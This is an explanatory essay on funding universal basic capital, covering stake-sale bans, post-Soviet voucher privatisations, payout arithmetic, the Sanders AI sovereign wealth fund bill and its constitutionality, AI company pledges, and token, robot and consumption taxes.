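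A ban on selling also hurts some people. Someone who owes $10,000 on a credit card at 25% interest pays $2,500 a year, while $10,000 of their stake brings in perhaps $400. Selling that part to clear the debt would leave them $2,100 a year better off. Someone with a terminal illness has even less reason to keep their stake, because the income ends when they die.

Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the old debate over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. People who received cash could use it to buy capital. One reason to restrict them is that they might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state to look after them. That would justify a waiting period or good advice, but a permanent ban needs a stronger argument, such as the danger to everyone else if a few people bought up most of the machines.

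A ban on selling a stake would do little without limits on borrowing against it. Someone who borrows $150,000 against a stake and passes all its income to the lender has in effect sold it. Belinfanti would therefore forbid people to use their shares as collateral or to sign away the income in advance. Altman's (2021) earlier plan for an American Equity Fund would let people spend each year's money and shares as they liked, but not sell or borrow against future distributions. Trammell and Ho point out that US law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security. No ban would fully prevent such borrowing, because lenders could still consider a reliable $12,000 a year when approving an ordinary loan.

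Denmark's trade unions proposed a compromise in 1971. According to Bruenig, each person would have received a certificate each year. They could not have sold it for at least seven years, and then only to the fund. This would have kept rich investors from buying up the certificates, though anyone who sold would still have lost the income.

People could move Roemer's coupons between mutual funds but not sell them for cash. These moves would still put some pressure on managers, because the coupon price of shares in a badly run company would fall. But a holder who expects to live five more years, and can't sell or bequeath the coupons, would have a strong incentive to choose companies that pay out all their profits and invest nothing. No country has tried the scheme.

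Russia tried giving people claims they could sell. From 1992 the government offered every citizen, children included, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Many sold while inflation was destroying their savings, often for around $10. At that price, the nearly 150 million vouchers were worth about $1.5 billion in total, although people could exchange them for shares in a large part of Russian industry.

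Ownership in Russia soon became highly concentrated, but the sale of vouchers was only one cause. In most companies, workers and managers used a separate option to buy 51% of the shares, which left less for everyone else. Many voucher funds collapsed or disappeared. In 1995–96, under a scheme that did not involve vouchers, the government handed control of several of the largest oil and metals companies to a few bankers in exchange for loans.

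Czechoslovakia did not let people sell their vouchers. In 1992 adults could buy a book of points for about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, and use the points only to bid for shares or to join an investment fund. The funds collected about 70% of the points in the first round. Viktor Kožený, who ran one group of funds, promised people ten times what they had paid for the book. People could sell their shares once they received them, and many did. Those who kept them often did badly too, because the people in charge of funds and companies moved assets into their own businesses, a practice Czechs called tunnelling.

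The Czech restriction ended too early to show how a permanent ban would work, but a ban on sales would not have stopped the tunnelling. Russia is better evidence that people in need will sell for very little, but they were selling claims on companies with unreliable accounts, under laws that hardly protected small shareholders. Someone with a stake in an index fund would be harder to cheat because they could look up its price. But they could still sell at a fair price, spend the money and have no stake ten years later.

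### How much a stake would pay

A fund with a payout rate of 4%, meaning it pays out 4% of its value each year, would need $300,000 per person to pay each person $12,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to about $100 trillion, or about $80 trillion if only adults were paid. Altman valued all US companies at about $50 trillion in 2021.

A higher payout rate makes the fund look more affordable. Paying each person $12,000 a year would require $240,000 of capital per person at 5%, the rate in Sanders's bill, and about $533,000 at Belinfanti's dividend yield of 2.25%. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each American just under $10 a month.

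A small deposit made at birth would still provide little income at 18. A $1,000 deposit that grows by 5% a year is worth about $2,400 after 18 years, and 4% of that is $96 a year. If the 5% includes inflation of 2.5%, the $2,400 will buy only about as much as $1,500 does today. To reach $300,000 by age 18, the deposit would have to be about $125,000.

Bruenig would set the payout rate at the fund's return after inflation. If investments earn 7% while prices rise by 3%, the fund can pay out about 4% a year and keep its purchasing power. To keep payments steady, he would apply the rate to the fund's average value over five years. In his example, the fund grows from $8 trillion to $12 trillion, averages $10 trillion, and pays $400 billion, or 3.3% of its latest value. After a crash, the payout would be a larger share of the fund. If the fund stood at $12 trillion for four years and then fell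 to $6 trillion, it would pay $432 billion, or more than 7% of what was left, and might have to sell many of its shares while prices were low.

A fund that owns shares in AI companies may have no cash to pay citizens. OpenAI, for example, has been running large losses, so it has no profits to distribute. A fund that held only OpenAI shares would have to sell some or make citizens wait.

If the fund owns 10% of an AI company and sells 4% of its holding each year, it will own about 6.6% of the company after ten years. A sale needn't leave citizens worse off than a dividend, because paying a dividend leaves the company with that much less money. But heavy selling can push the price down, and shares in a private company may have few buyers. Waiting to sell avoids both problems, and shares that rise by 10% a year are worth 2.6 times as much after ten years. But the shares could also fall, and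 in the meantime someone who has lost a job to AI gets nothing from the fund.

Attenborough proposes a special class of shares on which a company must pay out at least 90% of its earnings. A company that earns $10 a share and pays ordinary shareholders $2 would owe the fund another $7 a share. This would work for profitable companies that prefer to keep their cash, but companies that make a loss would still pay nothing. It would also leave companies with less to invest. Attenborough would make up for that with tax deductions, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost. An easier solution is for a broad fund to pay citizens out of its dividends from banks and retailers while its AI shares grow.

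The basic-income advocate Scott Santens would have the government collect new shares from companies every year and steadily sell them to pay citizens, instead of building up a fund and paying out a small percentage of it. Citizens could receive substantial payments much sooner. But if a later government stopped collecting new shares, the payments would soon end, whereas a fund that had kept its shares could go on paying.

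### Whether a stake keeps pace with the economy

Growiec and colleagues write that UBC is "naturally indexed" to the growing capital stock, while a government has to keep raising a UBI for it to keep up. This is true if UBC is a right to a fixed percentage of all capital income, but a fund can fall behind if it pays out too much.

Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, give an equation for a public fund that would receive company shares and part of a levy on automation. In words, it says:

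next year's fund = this year's fund × (1 + return) + new contributions − payouts

A fund that earns 5%, pays out 5% and receives nothing new stays the same size. If other capital grows by 3% a year, the fund's share of all capital halves in about 23 years, assuming that share was small to begin with. To keep its share, a fund has to grow at least as fast as other capital, which gives the general condition:

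payout rate ≤ return + new contributions − growth rate of other capital

All four terms are yearly percentages, and contributions are a percentage of the fund. The table shows a fund that starts with $300,000 per person, earns 5% and receives no contributions, while other capital grows by 3% a year. It leaves out inflation and population growth.

| Payout rate | Payment in first year | Payment after 25 years | Payment after 50 years | Fund relative to other capital after 50 years (start = 100) |
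|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6,000 | $12,600 | $26,300 | 100 |
| 4% | $12,000 | $15,400 | $19,700 | 38 |
| 5% | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 23 |

Only the fund that pays out 2% keeps pace, but people would have to accept smaller payments than the 4% fund's for about 35 years. To pay $12,000 from the first year at a 2% payout rate, the fund would need $600,000 per person, or about $200 trillion for the United States. Population growth would reduce each payment further, because more people would share the fund.

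A fund that keeps its shares and spends only the dividends may meet the condition without any planning. If companies earn 5% on their capital, pay out 2% and reinvest 3%, they grow by 3% and the fund still owns the same percentage of them. The fund falls behind if much of the growth comes from new companies that it doesn't own, or if existing companies sell new shares to other investors.

Full automation could make the condition much harder to meet. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the most patient investors and their descendants to end up with most of the wealth, because they spend little of what they earn. If other owners reinvested 90% of a 5% return, their capital would grow by 4.5% a year. To grow as fast, a public fund with the same return could pay out only 0.5% of its value each year, so it would need $2.4 million per person to pay each citizen $12,000 a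 year.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the stake. The 5% fund in the table would go on paying $15,000 a year, which might be enough to keep people out of poverty, but it would not stop a small group from owning nearly everything.

A fund that earns 5% and pays out 4% grows by only 1% a year. If other capital grows by 3%, the fund needs new contributions worth 2% of its value each year to keep pace, or about $2 trillion for a fund of $100 trillion. Altman's plan includes regular contributions, since large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year.

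## Funding by transferring company shares

A public fund can acquire shares without buying them if the law makes companies issue them. A government could take a large block once or a small one every year. Either would be an equity levy, a tax that a company pays in its own shares. Companies could also donate shares, and several have talked about it. The most detailed plan is a one-off levy in a US bill.

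### What the Sanders bill would do

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would give a federal fund half of every sizeable AI company. The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025).

Existing shareholders would keep their shares, and companies would issue new ones to the fund. The bill sets the tax at the number of new shares that would leave the fund with half of the total. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 more, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* Issuing only 50 would give the fund 50 out of 150 shares, or a third. In general, a company has to issue f ÷ (1 − f) new shares for each existing one to give a fund a fraction f of the company.

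Someone who owned 10% of the company before the levy would own 5% afterwards. This is dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Financially, the owner would be no better off than if they had handed over half their shares, though a court might treat the two differently.

A company would owe the tax once its yearly revenue from AI passed $200 million. AI business includes running data centres, making the chips and computers inside them, making or researching advanced robots, and developing or selling any model that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would have to pay. A company that paid too little would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if its shareholders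 stayed mostly the same.

AI companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. The AI company could not run any other business, share directors with a company that does, or be owned by one. Alphabet would have to separate its AI from its search engine, which depends on that AI. By comparison, AT&T took two years to carry out the break-up it agreed to in 1982. The wording also seems to require Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI, since Microsoft has other businesses.

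Whenever a covered company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Otherwise, each new issue would reduce the fund's stake below half.

Seven commissioners would run the fund, cast its votes and choose its directors on company boards. The president would pick the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with at most four from one party, and could fire them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. Half of a company's votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and the law would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

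The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. Congress could send the money to citizens or use it for health care, education, housing or the environment. Nobody would have an account, a share or a right to a payment. The bill would create a public wealth fund, but Congress would still have to pass a dividend law to turn it into universal basic capital.

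### Checking the $7 trillion and the $1,000

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. This is consistent with an annual payout of 5 per cent, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. However, the headline in Reason gives the amount as $1,000 a month. Monthly payments of that size would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years.

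The $7 trillion figure is harder to check because it implies that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion, and the summary doesn't list them. According to LPE Project, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced plans to list on the stock market at valuations of about $1 trillion, so half of each would supply only $1 trillion in total. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI parts of big technology companies. Those parts have no market price of their own because they haven't yet been separated from the rest of their companies.

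Current valuations are also too high to use here, because investors would pay less for a company that had to break itself up in 90 days, match every later share issue and seat directors who may put other goals ahead of profit. If these requirements lowered the companies' total value by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and could pay about $720 a person.

The fund would also be short of cash, because AI companies don't usually pay dividends (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). If dividends came to 0.5% of the companies' value, a $7 trillion fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. To pay out 5% of its value a year, the fund would have to sell 4.5% of its shares every year, and its stake in the companies would fall from half to a quarter in about 15 years.

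The bill neither requires nor forbids such sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing for LPE Project, think the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. That is too optimistic, because the fund would lose its guaranteed veto with the first sale, although 40% of the votes would still give it a lot of influence.

Even so, most people would come out ahead financially if Congress paid the full $1,000 and the companies kept their value. Eight technology companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has a little over $4,000 in those eight companies. If the levy took half of each company, that saver would lose about $2,000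 and get it back in two years of payments. Someone with $1 million in the fund would lose about $200,000.

### What a levy does to new investment

A levy need not discourage investment if investors did not foresee it and do not expect another. Owners of data centres that are already built gain nothing by switching them off. The levy leaves these owners poorer, but a new data centre is as good an investment as it was before.

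Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after such a levy, and the fund owns half of it. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. If the data centre is worth more than $10 billion, every existing owner gains, including the fund. So the same projects go ahead as would have without the levy.

The Sanders bill would change this by applying the tax to later share issues. The company would have to give the fund one new share for each share it sold, so the fund would get half of the data centre without paying for any of it. The new investors' $10 billion would have to come out of the other half, so the data centre would have to be worth more than $20 billion for the company's private shareholders to gain anything.

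A company could get around this by borrowing or by spending its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost as well as get half the benefit. Nvidia has large profits, but a young company with no profits and little collateral has to sell shares, so the rule would be hardest on the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

The levy would also change how companies pay staff, giving them a strong reason to stop using shares. If a company gives an engineer $1 million in shares and then has to match them, its private shareholders bear the full $1 million. If it pays her in cash, they bear half and the fund bears the rest. To close an obvious loophole, the bill includes awards that a company granted before the levy but hands over afterwards.

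Each company would owe the levy only once, but the levy would be permanent for the industry, since every start-up would owe it on reaching $200 million. Take a start-up that needs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $150 million. Its backers get $15 million on average, so it is worth funding. If the levy takes half of any success, they get only $7.5 million on average and would not invest. The fund would share in the successes without having paid for any of the failures.

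The threshold would also distort the decisions of companies just below it. Imagine a company with $199 million of AI revenue that investors value at $2 billion. If it sells a little more, its owners are left with $1 billion, and the company's value has to double to $4 billion before they recover the loss. They might turn customers away to avoid this. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because the bill counts related companies together. But if the competition authorities allowed it, the owners could sell the company for cash to a larger one that has already paid the levy. They would get the full price and owe nothing. The bill would therefore give small AI companies a reason to sell themselves to big ones, even though fair competition is one of its stated goals.

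Congress could remove much of this by exempting later share issues and by raising the rate gradually from zero at the threshold. But the exemption would let the fund's stake be diluted from 50% to about 28% after 20 years if companies increased their number of shares by 3% a year. The fund's holding would not lose value in proportion, because new investors would have paid for their shares and the fund would own a smaller part of a richer company.

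It is harder to persuade investors that the government won't repeat the levy. If they think there is a 20% chance of another 50% levy, they expect to lose 10% of whatever they build, so a project that costs $100 million has to be worth $111 million to break even. A government can promise never to repeat the levy, but a second surprise levy would look as painless to it as the first. In a 1989 history of one-off wealth taxes, the economist Barry Eichengreen found that long public debates usually gave owners time to move their money. The one clear success was in Japan during the Allied occupation after the Second World War. Sanders announced his plan in a newspaper, which may also give owners time to move their money.

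The more of AI companies' income is rent, the less investment the levy would prevent. A company that expects $30 billion from a $10 billion data centre would build it even under the matching rule, while one that expects $12 billion would not. Nobody knows how many projects there are of each kind. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI and slow its progress, but think the harms of AI are worse.

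The economist Dean Baker, whose proposal Avi-Yonah describes, would exempt companies from the corporate income tax in exchange for shares. The government's stake in each company would equal the tax rate, currently 21%. A company with $100 of profit now pays $21 in tax and has $79 left for its shareholders. Under Baker's plan, it would pay no tax, and if it distributed the whole $100, the government would get $21 as a shareholder.

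Honest taxpayers would lose nothing, and companies that report large profits to investors but small ones to the tax office would have to share them. The drawback for UBC is that only the tax that companies now avoid would be new money. The rest of what the fund paid to citizens would come out of the existing budget.

### Would an equity levy be constitutional?

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, but does not say on what grounds. Legal scholars have focused on whether the levy is a tax and, if so, whether it is a kind that Congress can impose.

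Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't take private property without paying for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that seizing half of a company's stock is a taking, whatever Congress calls it, because otherwise the government could take your house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. The legal blog published this argument before the bill's text appeared, and assumed that the government would seize existing shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares confiscates nothing and only dilutes the old ones. That is a weak defence of a 50% levy, since shareholders lose just as much money either way.

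The history of taxes paid in goods offers a better argument for treating a levy of shares as a tax. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. On one reading of later cases, a demand for money or something equally interchangeable is a tax, while a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. No court has decided which of these a demand for shares would be, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the most substantial hurdle. Shares that trade every day are close to cash, but shares in a private company are much less so because they may change hands only twice a year, at a negotiated price.

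Bearer-Friend and Polcz also quote three tests from Glogower's *Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (2024). A charge looks more like a taking if it falls on a particular person, concerns a particular piece of property, or pays for a particular purpose. The levy looks like a tax on the first test, because it would apply to every company above a revenue threshold, but more like a taking on the other two, because it would claim particular shares and put them into a special fund.

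Even if the levy is a tax, it might be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. West Virginia has about 0.5% of Americans, so AI companies there would have to supply about $36 billion of a $7 trillion levy, but the state has no such companies. A direct tax on AI shares would therefore be impossible in practice. Glogower writes that the Supreme Court has turned this rule into the most important limit on Congress's power to tax.

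The bill nominally avoids the rule by calling the levy an excise, a tax on an activity. Excises don't have to be divided among the states by population. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that courts would probably see the levy as having the economic effect of a property tax. The excise label is hard to defend because what a company over the threshold owes depends on its value, not on how much AI business it does. Whether Congress can tax wealth without dividing the tax by population is unsettled. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Moore v. United States* (2024), according to *The Constitution and Public Finance* (2026).

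A safer design would set the tax in dollars and let companies pay it in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that courts have long accepted payment in kind, and that the biggest doubt is about tax bills set in shares. Setting the tax in dollars would help with the takings problem but not with the rule about direct taxes.

### A few new shares every year

If a company issues new shares equal to a fraction i of its existing ones every year and gives them to a fund that never sells, the fund's part after n years is

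1 − 1 ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ

The table shows the result for three rates. In 2022 the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed a 0.2% tax on the value of large companies' stock, which companies could pay in shares. Altman proposed the 2.5% rate in 2021.

| New shares each year | Fund's part after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 9% | 18% | 39% |
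| 2.5% | 22% | 39% | 71% |

Yearly collections would shrink the private shareholders' stake without ever eliminating it, though Avi-Yonah worries that they could dilute it completely. Private shareholders would lose their majority after 28 years at a rate of 2.5%, or after 70 years at 1%.

Investors would anticipate these share issues and respond to them. Someone who wants a 5% return and loses 1% of a company each year to dilution needs the company to earn about 6%. If dilution is 2.5% a year, the company has to earn about 7.6%. Projects that would earn more than 5% but less than the required rate wouldn't be funded. But if every company has to issue shares, there is no threshold at which the obligation suddenly begins. Nor would investors suddenly lose half a company and perhaps fear that it would happen again.

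Avi-Yonah also finds it strange to collect shares in years when a company makes no profit. For AI companies, that may be the policy's main attraction. A developer can lose billions a year and still be worth a trillion dollars because investors expect profits later. A tax on profits would collect nothing in the meantime, while a share issue would give the public part of those expected profits without using any of the company's cash. Taxing a company's founder on the same wealth is harder because she may own shares that she can't easily sell or value, and she can move abroad, as the online magazine Reboot argues.

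The 2016 version of Varoufakis's public trust would take a percentage of each company's shares once, when the company listed on the stock market. Listing is a convenient time because the company is usually issuing shares anyway and the market is about to set a price. But companies that are already listed would never contribute, so the trust would take decades to own much of the economy. The requirement would also give private companies another reason to stay private.

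Sweden came closest to trying yearly share issues. In the 1970s its unions kept wages for similar work about the same across companies, which left the most profitable companies with money they could have paid their workers. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the main union confederation, proposed that larger companies issue shares worth 20% of each year's profits to union-run funds. A company whose yearly profit was 10% of its value would issue shares worth 2% of its value each year, so the funds would own half of it after about 35 years.

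Business owners understood this arithmetic, and tens of thousands of people marched against the plan in Stockholm in October 1983. The law parliament passed that December was much weaker. Companies paid cash, through a tax on high profits and a small charge on wages, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund could hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company. Part of the return went to the public pension system, and no worker or citizen had a stake in their own name. After the Social Democrats lost the 1991 election, the new government closed the funds and used much of the money to set up research foundations.

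Sweden's experience is better evidence about the politics of share transfers than about how yearly dilution affects investment, because no company ever had to issue a share. The plan was to transfer control slowly, which gave opponents years to organise. No citizen lost a payment when the funds closed, and a fund that had been sending everyone a cheque might have been harder to abolish.

### Gifts and pledges

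Companies could avoid the legal trouble by giving voluntarily. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a sizeable fraction of the world's economic output. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so 1% of it would be more than $1 trillion in profit, several times what any company has earned in a year.

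Agreeing early to share a windfall costs a company little because the windfall is unlikely. If a company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $500 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million. The same promise would cost far more once a windfall looked likely, so the contract has to be binding from the start. It would give the public part of the profits rather than shares, so the public would have no shareholder votes and would receive nothing from a company whose profits were large but fell short of a windfall.

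Sanders's summary quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no investments. It also quotes Anthropic's suggestion of national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Both are suggestions to governments, and neither commits the company to giving up any of its shares.

In July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks to give the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each American. A 4% annual payout would give each person about $6 a year. If all the companies included in Sanders's $14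 trillion figure gave 5%, the payment would be about $80 a year.

SpaceX's gift to children's investment accounts in October 2026 reached individuals more directly than a stake held by the Treasury would, but it does not entitle them to another gift.

| Gift or pledge | Is it binding? | Who decides on the terms? | Would citizens have a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, once a company signs | The company and whoever it signs with | Only if the contract gives them one |
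| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No | Congress, if it took up the idea | Yes, every citizen |
| 5% of each leading AI company | No, unless the companies agree to it | The companies and the administration | Nobody has published terms that give them one |
| SpaceX's gift | Not beyond the gift itself | SpaceX | Yes, but only children with accounts |

A stake based on a private agreement is also easier to lose than one based on a law. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn in their article for LPE Project that the current administration or the next could undo such an agreement without consulting the public. They also suspect that companies would want something in return, such as lighter regulation.

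### The stakes the US government already has

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It bought many of them rather than receiving them through a levy or as a gift. The Congressional Research Service lists $8.9 billion for shares in Intel and $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum computing companies. Much of the money for Intel came from grants that Congress had meant to give without taking shares in return. None of these purchases gives citizens a personal claim, and any return belongs to the government.

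Intel's case also casts doubt on whether such transfers would be voluntary. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) reports on documents from a shareholder lawsuit that show how Intel came to give up a 9.9% stake in 2025. A government lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the board's papers contained a warning that refusing would have consequences. An AI company that depends on federal contracts or export permits might find it just as hard to refuse an invitation to donate 5% of its shares.

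The administration still has no deal with AI developers. In June it had made no decision, and Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. The Congressional Research Service found that no details were public by July. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the Sanders bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans.

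Trump has since mused in public about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. Primack reports that on 1 December senior White House officials said people should take those remarks seriously. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026), Trump had not yet raised the idea with the company, and no size, price or timetable had been set.

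## Funding from taxes, borrowing and public assets

When a government buys shares at the market price, the cost falls on taxpayers, on whoever bears the risk of new public debt, or on people who would have benefited from the public assets it sells to raise the money. The companies' owners bear none of it. The share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so if they expect an AI company to earn huge rents, the state pays for those rents when it buys. Citizens get an unusually good return only if the company beats those expectations.

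Building a large fund from taxes would also take decades. One per cent of US national output is roughly $320 billion a year, or about $940 a person. If the government taxed people that much every year for 20 years and invested the money at a 5% return, the fund would reach about $10.6 trillion. Paying out 4% of the fund each year would then give each person about $1,250 a year with no further tax.

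### Taxing purchases instead of machines

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work, which would raise less if the labour share fell. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise as a share of output:

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%.

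As long as people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on a consumption tax. A constant tax of 25% on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on the wealth people already own. Someone with $1 million can buy only $800,000 worth of goods. Saving less doesn't help them, because the tax takes the same fraction whether they spend the money this year or in 30 years. The tax therefore falls on existing wealth without discouraging new investment.

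A tax on the normal return makes investment less attractive. A 20% tax cuts the normal return on a $100,000 machine from $5,000 a year to $4,000, so nobody buys the machine unless it earns at least $6,250 before tax.

Korinek and Lockwood also draw on the principle of production efficiency, which the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees set out in 1971. Under this principle, a government should tax finished goods and leave companies free to make them in the cheapest way. For example, a bakery might be able to bake its bread with a robot for $90 a day or with extra workers for $100. If the government charges $20 a day for using a robot, the bakery hires the workers. The government then collects nothing, and making the same bread uses $10 more of the economy's resources. A tax on bread would raise money, and the bakery would still use the robot.

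Taxes on robots and computing hardware work like the charge on the bakery's robot, so Korinek and Lockwood see them as a fallback. They prefer taxes on AI services that households buy, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaner's visit. One version is a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and developers often charge by the token. To keep production efficient, the tax would have to exempt businesses or refund what they pay, as value-added tax does.

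Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing rent, since such a tax needn't stop any worthwhile investment. Rent is hard to tell from the normal return, but in theory a cash-flow tax can separate them by letting a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, but not the interest on its loans. At a rate of 30%, buying a $100,000 machine cuts the company's tax bill by $30,000, so the government in effect pays for 30% of the machine and later takes 30% of what it earns. An investment that was just worthwhile before the tax still is, and the government makes money overall only on investments that earn more.

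However, a start-up with no profits has no tax bill to cut, so the government would have to send it $30,000 in cash. Korinek and Lockwood think this equal treatment of gains and losses is hard to achieve in practice. High profits may also be a reward for taking a risk that usually fails, and taxing those profits as rent would discourage people from taking the risk.

### When a tax on AI or robots is worth its cost

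The bakery example assumes that the workers could do something equally useful elsewhere. If they would otherwise be unemployed, hiring them costs society less than $100 a day, and the robot may cost more. Several economists have found reasons to tax robots or AI when workers can't easily move to other work.

In a 2022 paper, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found it best to tax robots while people in routine jobs are too far into their careers to change occupation. Once those people have retired, the best tax rate on robots in their model is zero.

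*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with office workers and manual workers. The government wants to even out incomes, but if it takes too much from the better paid, they work less. As long as office workers earn more, AI narrows the pay gap by competing with them, so the best policy is to subsidise AI. If AI lowers office pay so far that office workers start to consider manual jobs, more AI makes inequality worse. The best policy is then to tax AI and subsidise traditional machinery and manual work. The model has no separate class of owners, so it can't show whether an AI tax is a good way to move income from owners to everyone else.

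Korinek and Lockwood describe another reason for a robot tax, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. The tax could push companies to develop technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, but this benefit ends once human work has lost most of its value.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a company saves the full wages of the workers it lays off but loses only a small part of what they used to spend. Other companies lose the rest. This is a good reason for a tax if total spending falls, but a weaker one if the companies' owners spend or invest the savings.

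These taxes are an unreliable way to pay for UBC because they are meant to change what companies do. A robot tax raises less money the more it deters companies from replacing workers with machines.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return in two situations. One is when evasion or a shift to untaxed work at home limits how much a consumption tax can raise. A small tax on capital income then does little harm, because the first investments it deters are those that were barely worth making.

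The other is an economy in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. Korinek and Lockwood compare its capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If growth is fast and people have a stronger wish for some of the gains early, the best tax rate rises to about 11%.

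That second situation may arrive before AGI does. An investor who reinvests 90% of her income already pays little consumption tax on it, and her share of the economy's capital can keep growing. Anyone who wants UBC mainly to prevent concentrated power has a reason to tax her capital now, even if that reduces investment somewhat.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives two more reasons to worry less about capital taxes. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and he thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He also thinks losing some investment would matter little in an economy with plenty of everything. This second reason seems right for the far future, but it doesn't help a government that still needs investment to reach that level of abundance.

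### Token and electricity taxes in practice

Billionaire Tom Steyer proposed a token tax in his campaign for governor of California. According to Barrientos in *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*, AI companies would pay a fraction of a cent per token into a state wealth fund. The fund would be worth $2.4 billion, or about $61 for each Californian, and a 4% payout would give each person about $2.50 a year.

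A fixed charge per token also takes up a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 5% of a $2 price, but 50% if the price falls to 20 cents. A tax set as a percentage of sales avoids this, but its revenue would shrink if income moved from AI software to hardware. In their survey of policies, Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality for a while and eventually become irrelevant. A government that wants to fund UBC with a token tax should therefore collect the money early and invest it in assets that will outlast the tax.

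Electricity is easier to measure, since utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But meter readings don't show whether a data centre is running an AI model or storing photos, and a company can move its computing to a state without the tax. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes in general have a political advantage, because Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, whereas many other laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

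### A data dividend

Governor Gavin Newsom of California suggested in 2019 that technology companies should pay the public for its data. He asked the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, to work out how. In the resulting study, as Berggruen and Gardels describe it, companies with more than $1 billion in revenue would pay the state a tax of 1% of what they earned in California from running platforms such as eBay and Uber, selling targeted advertising, and selling personal data. Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year.

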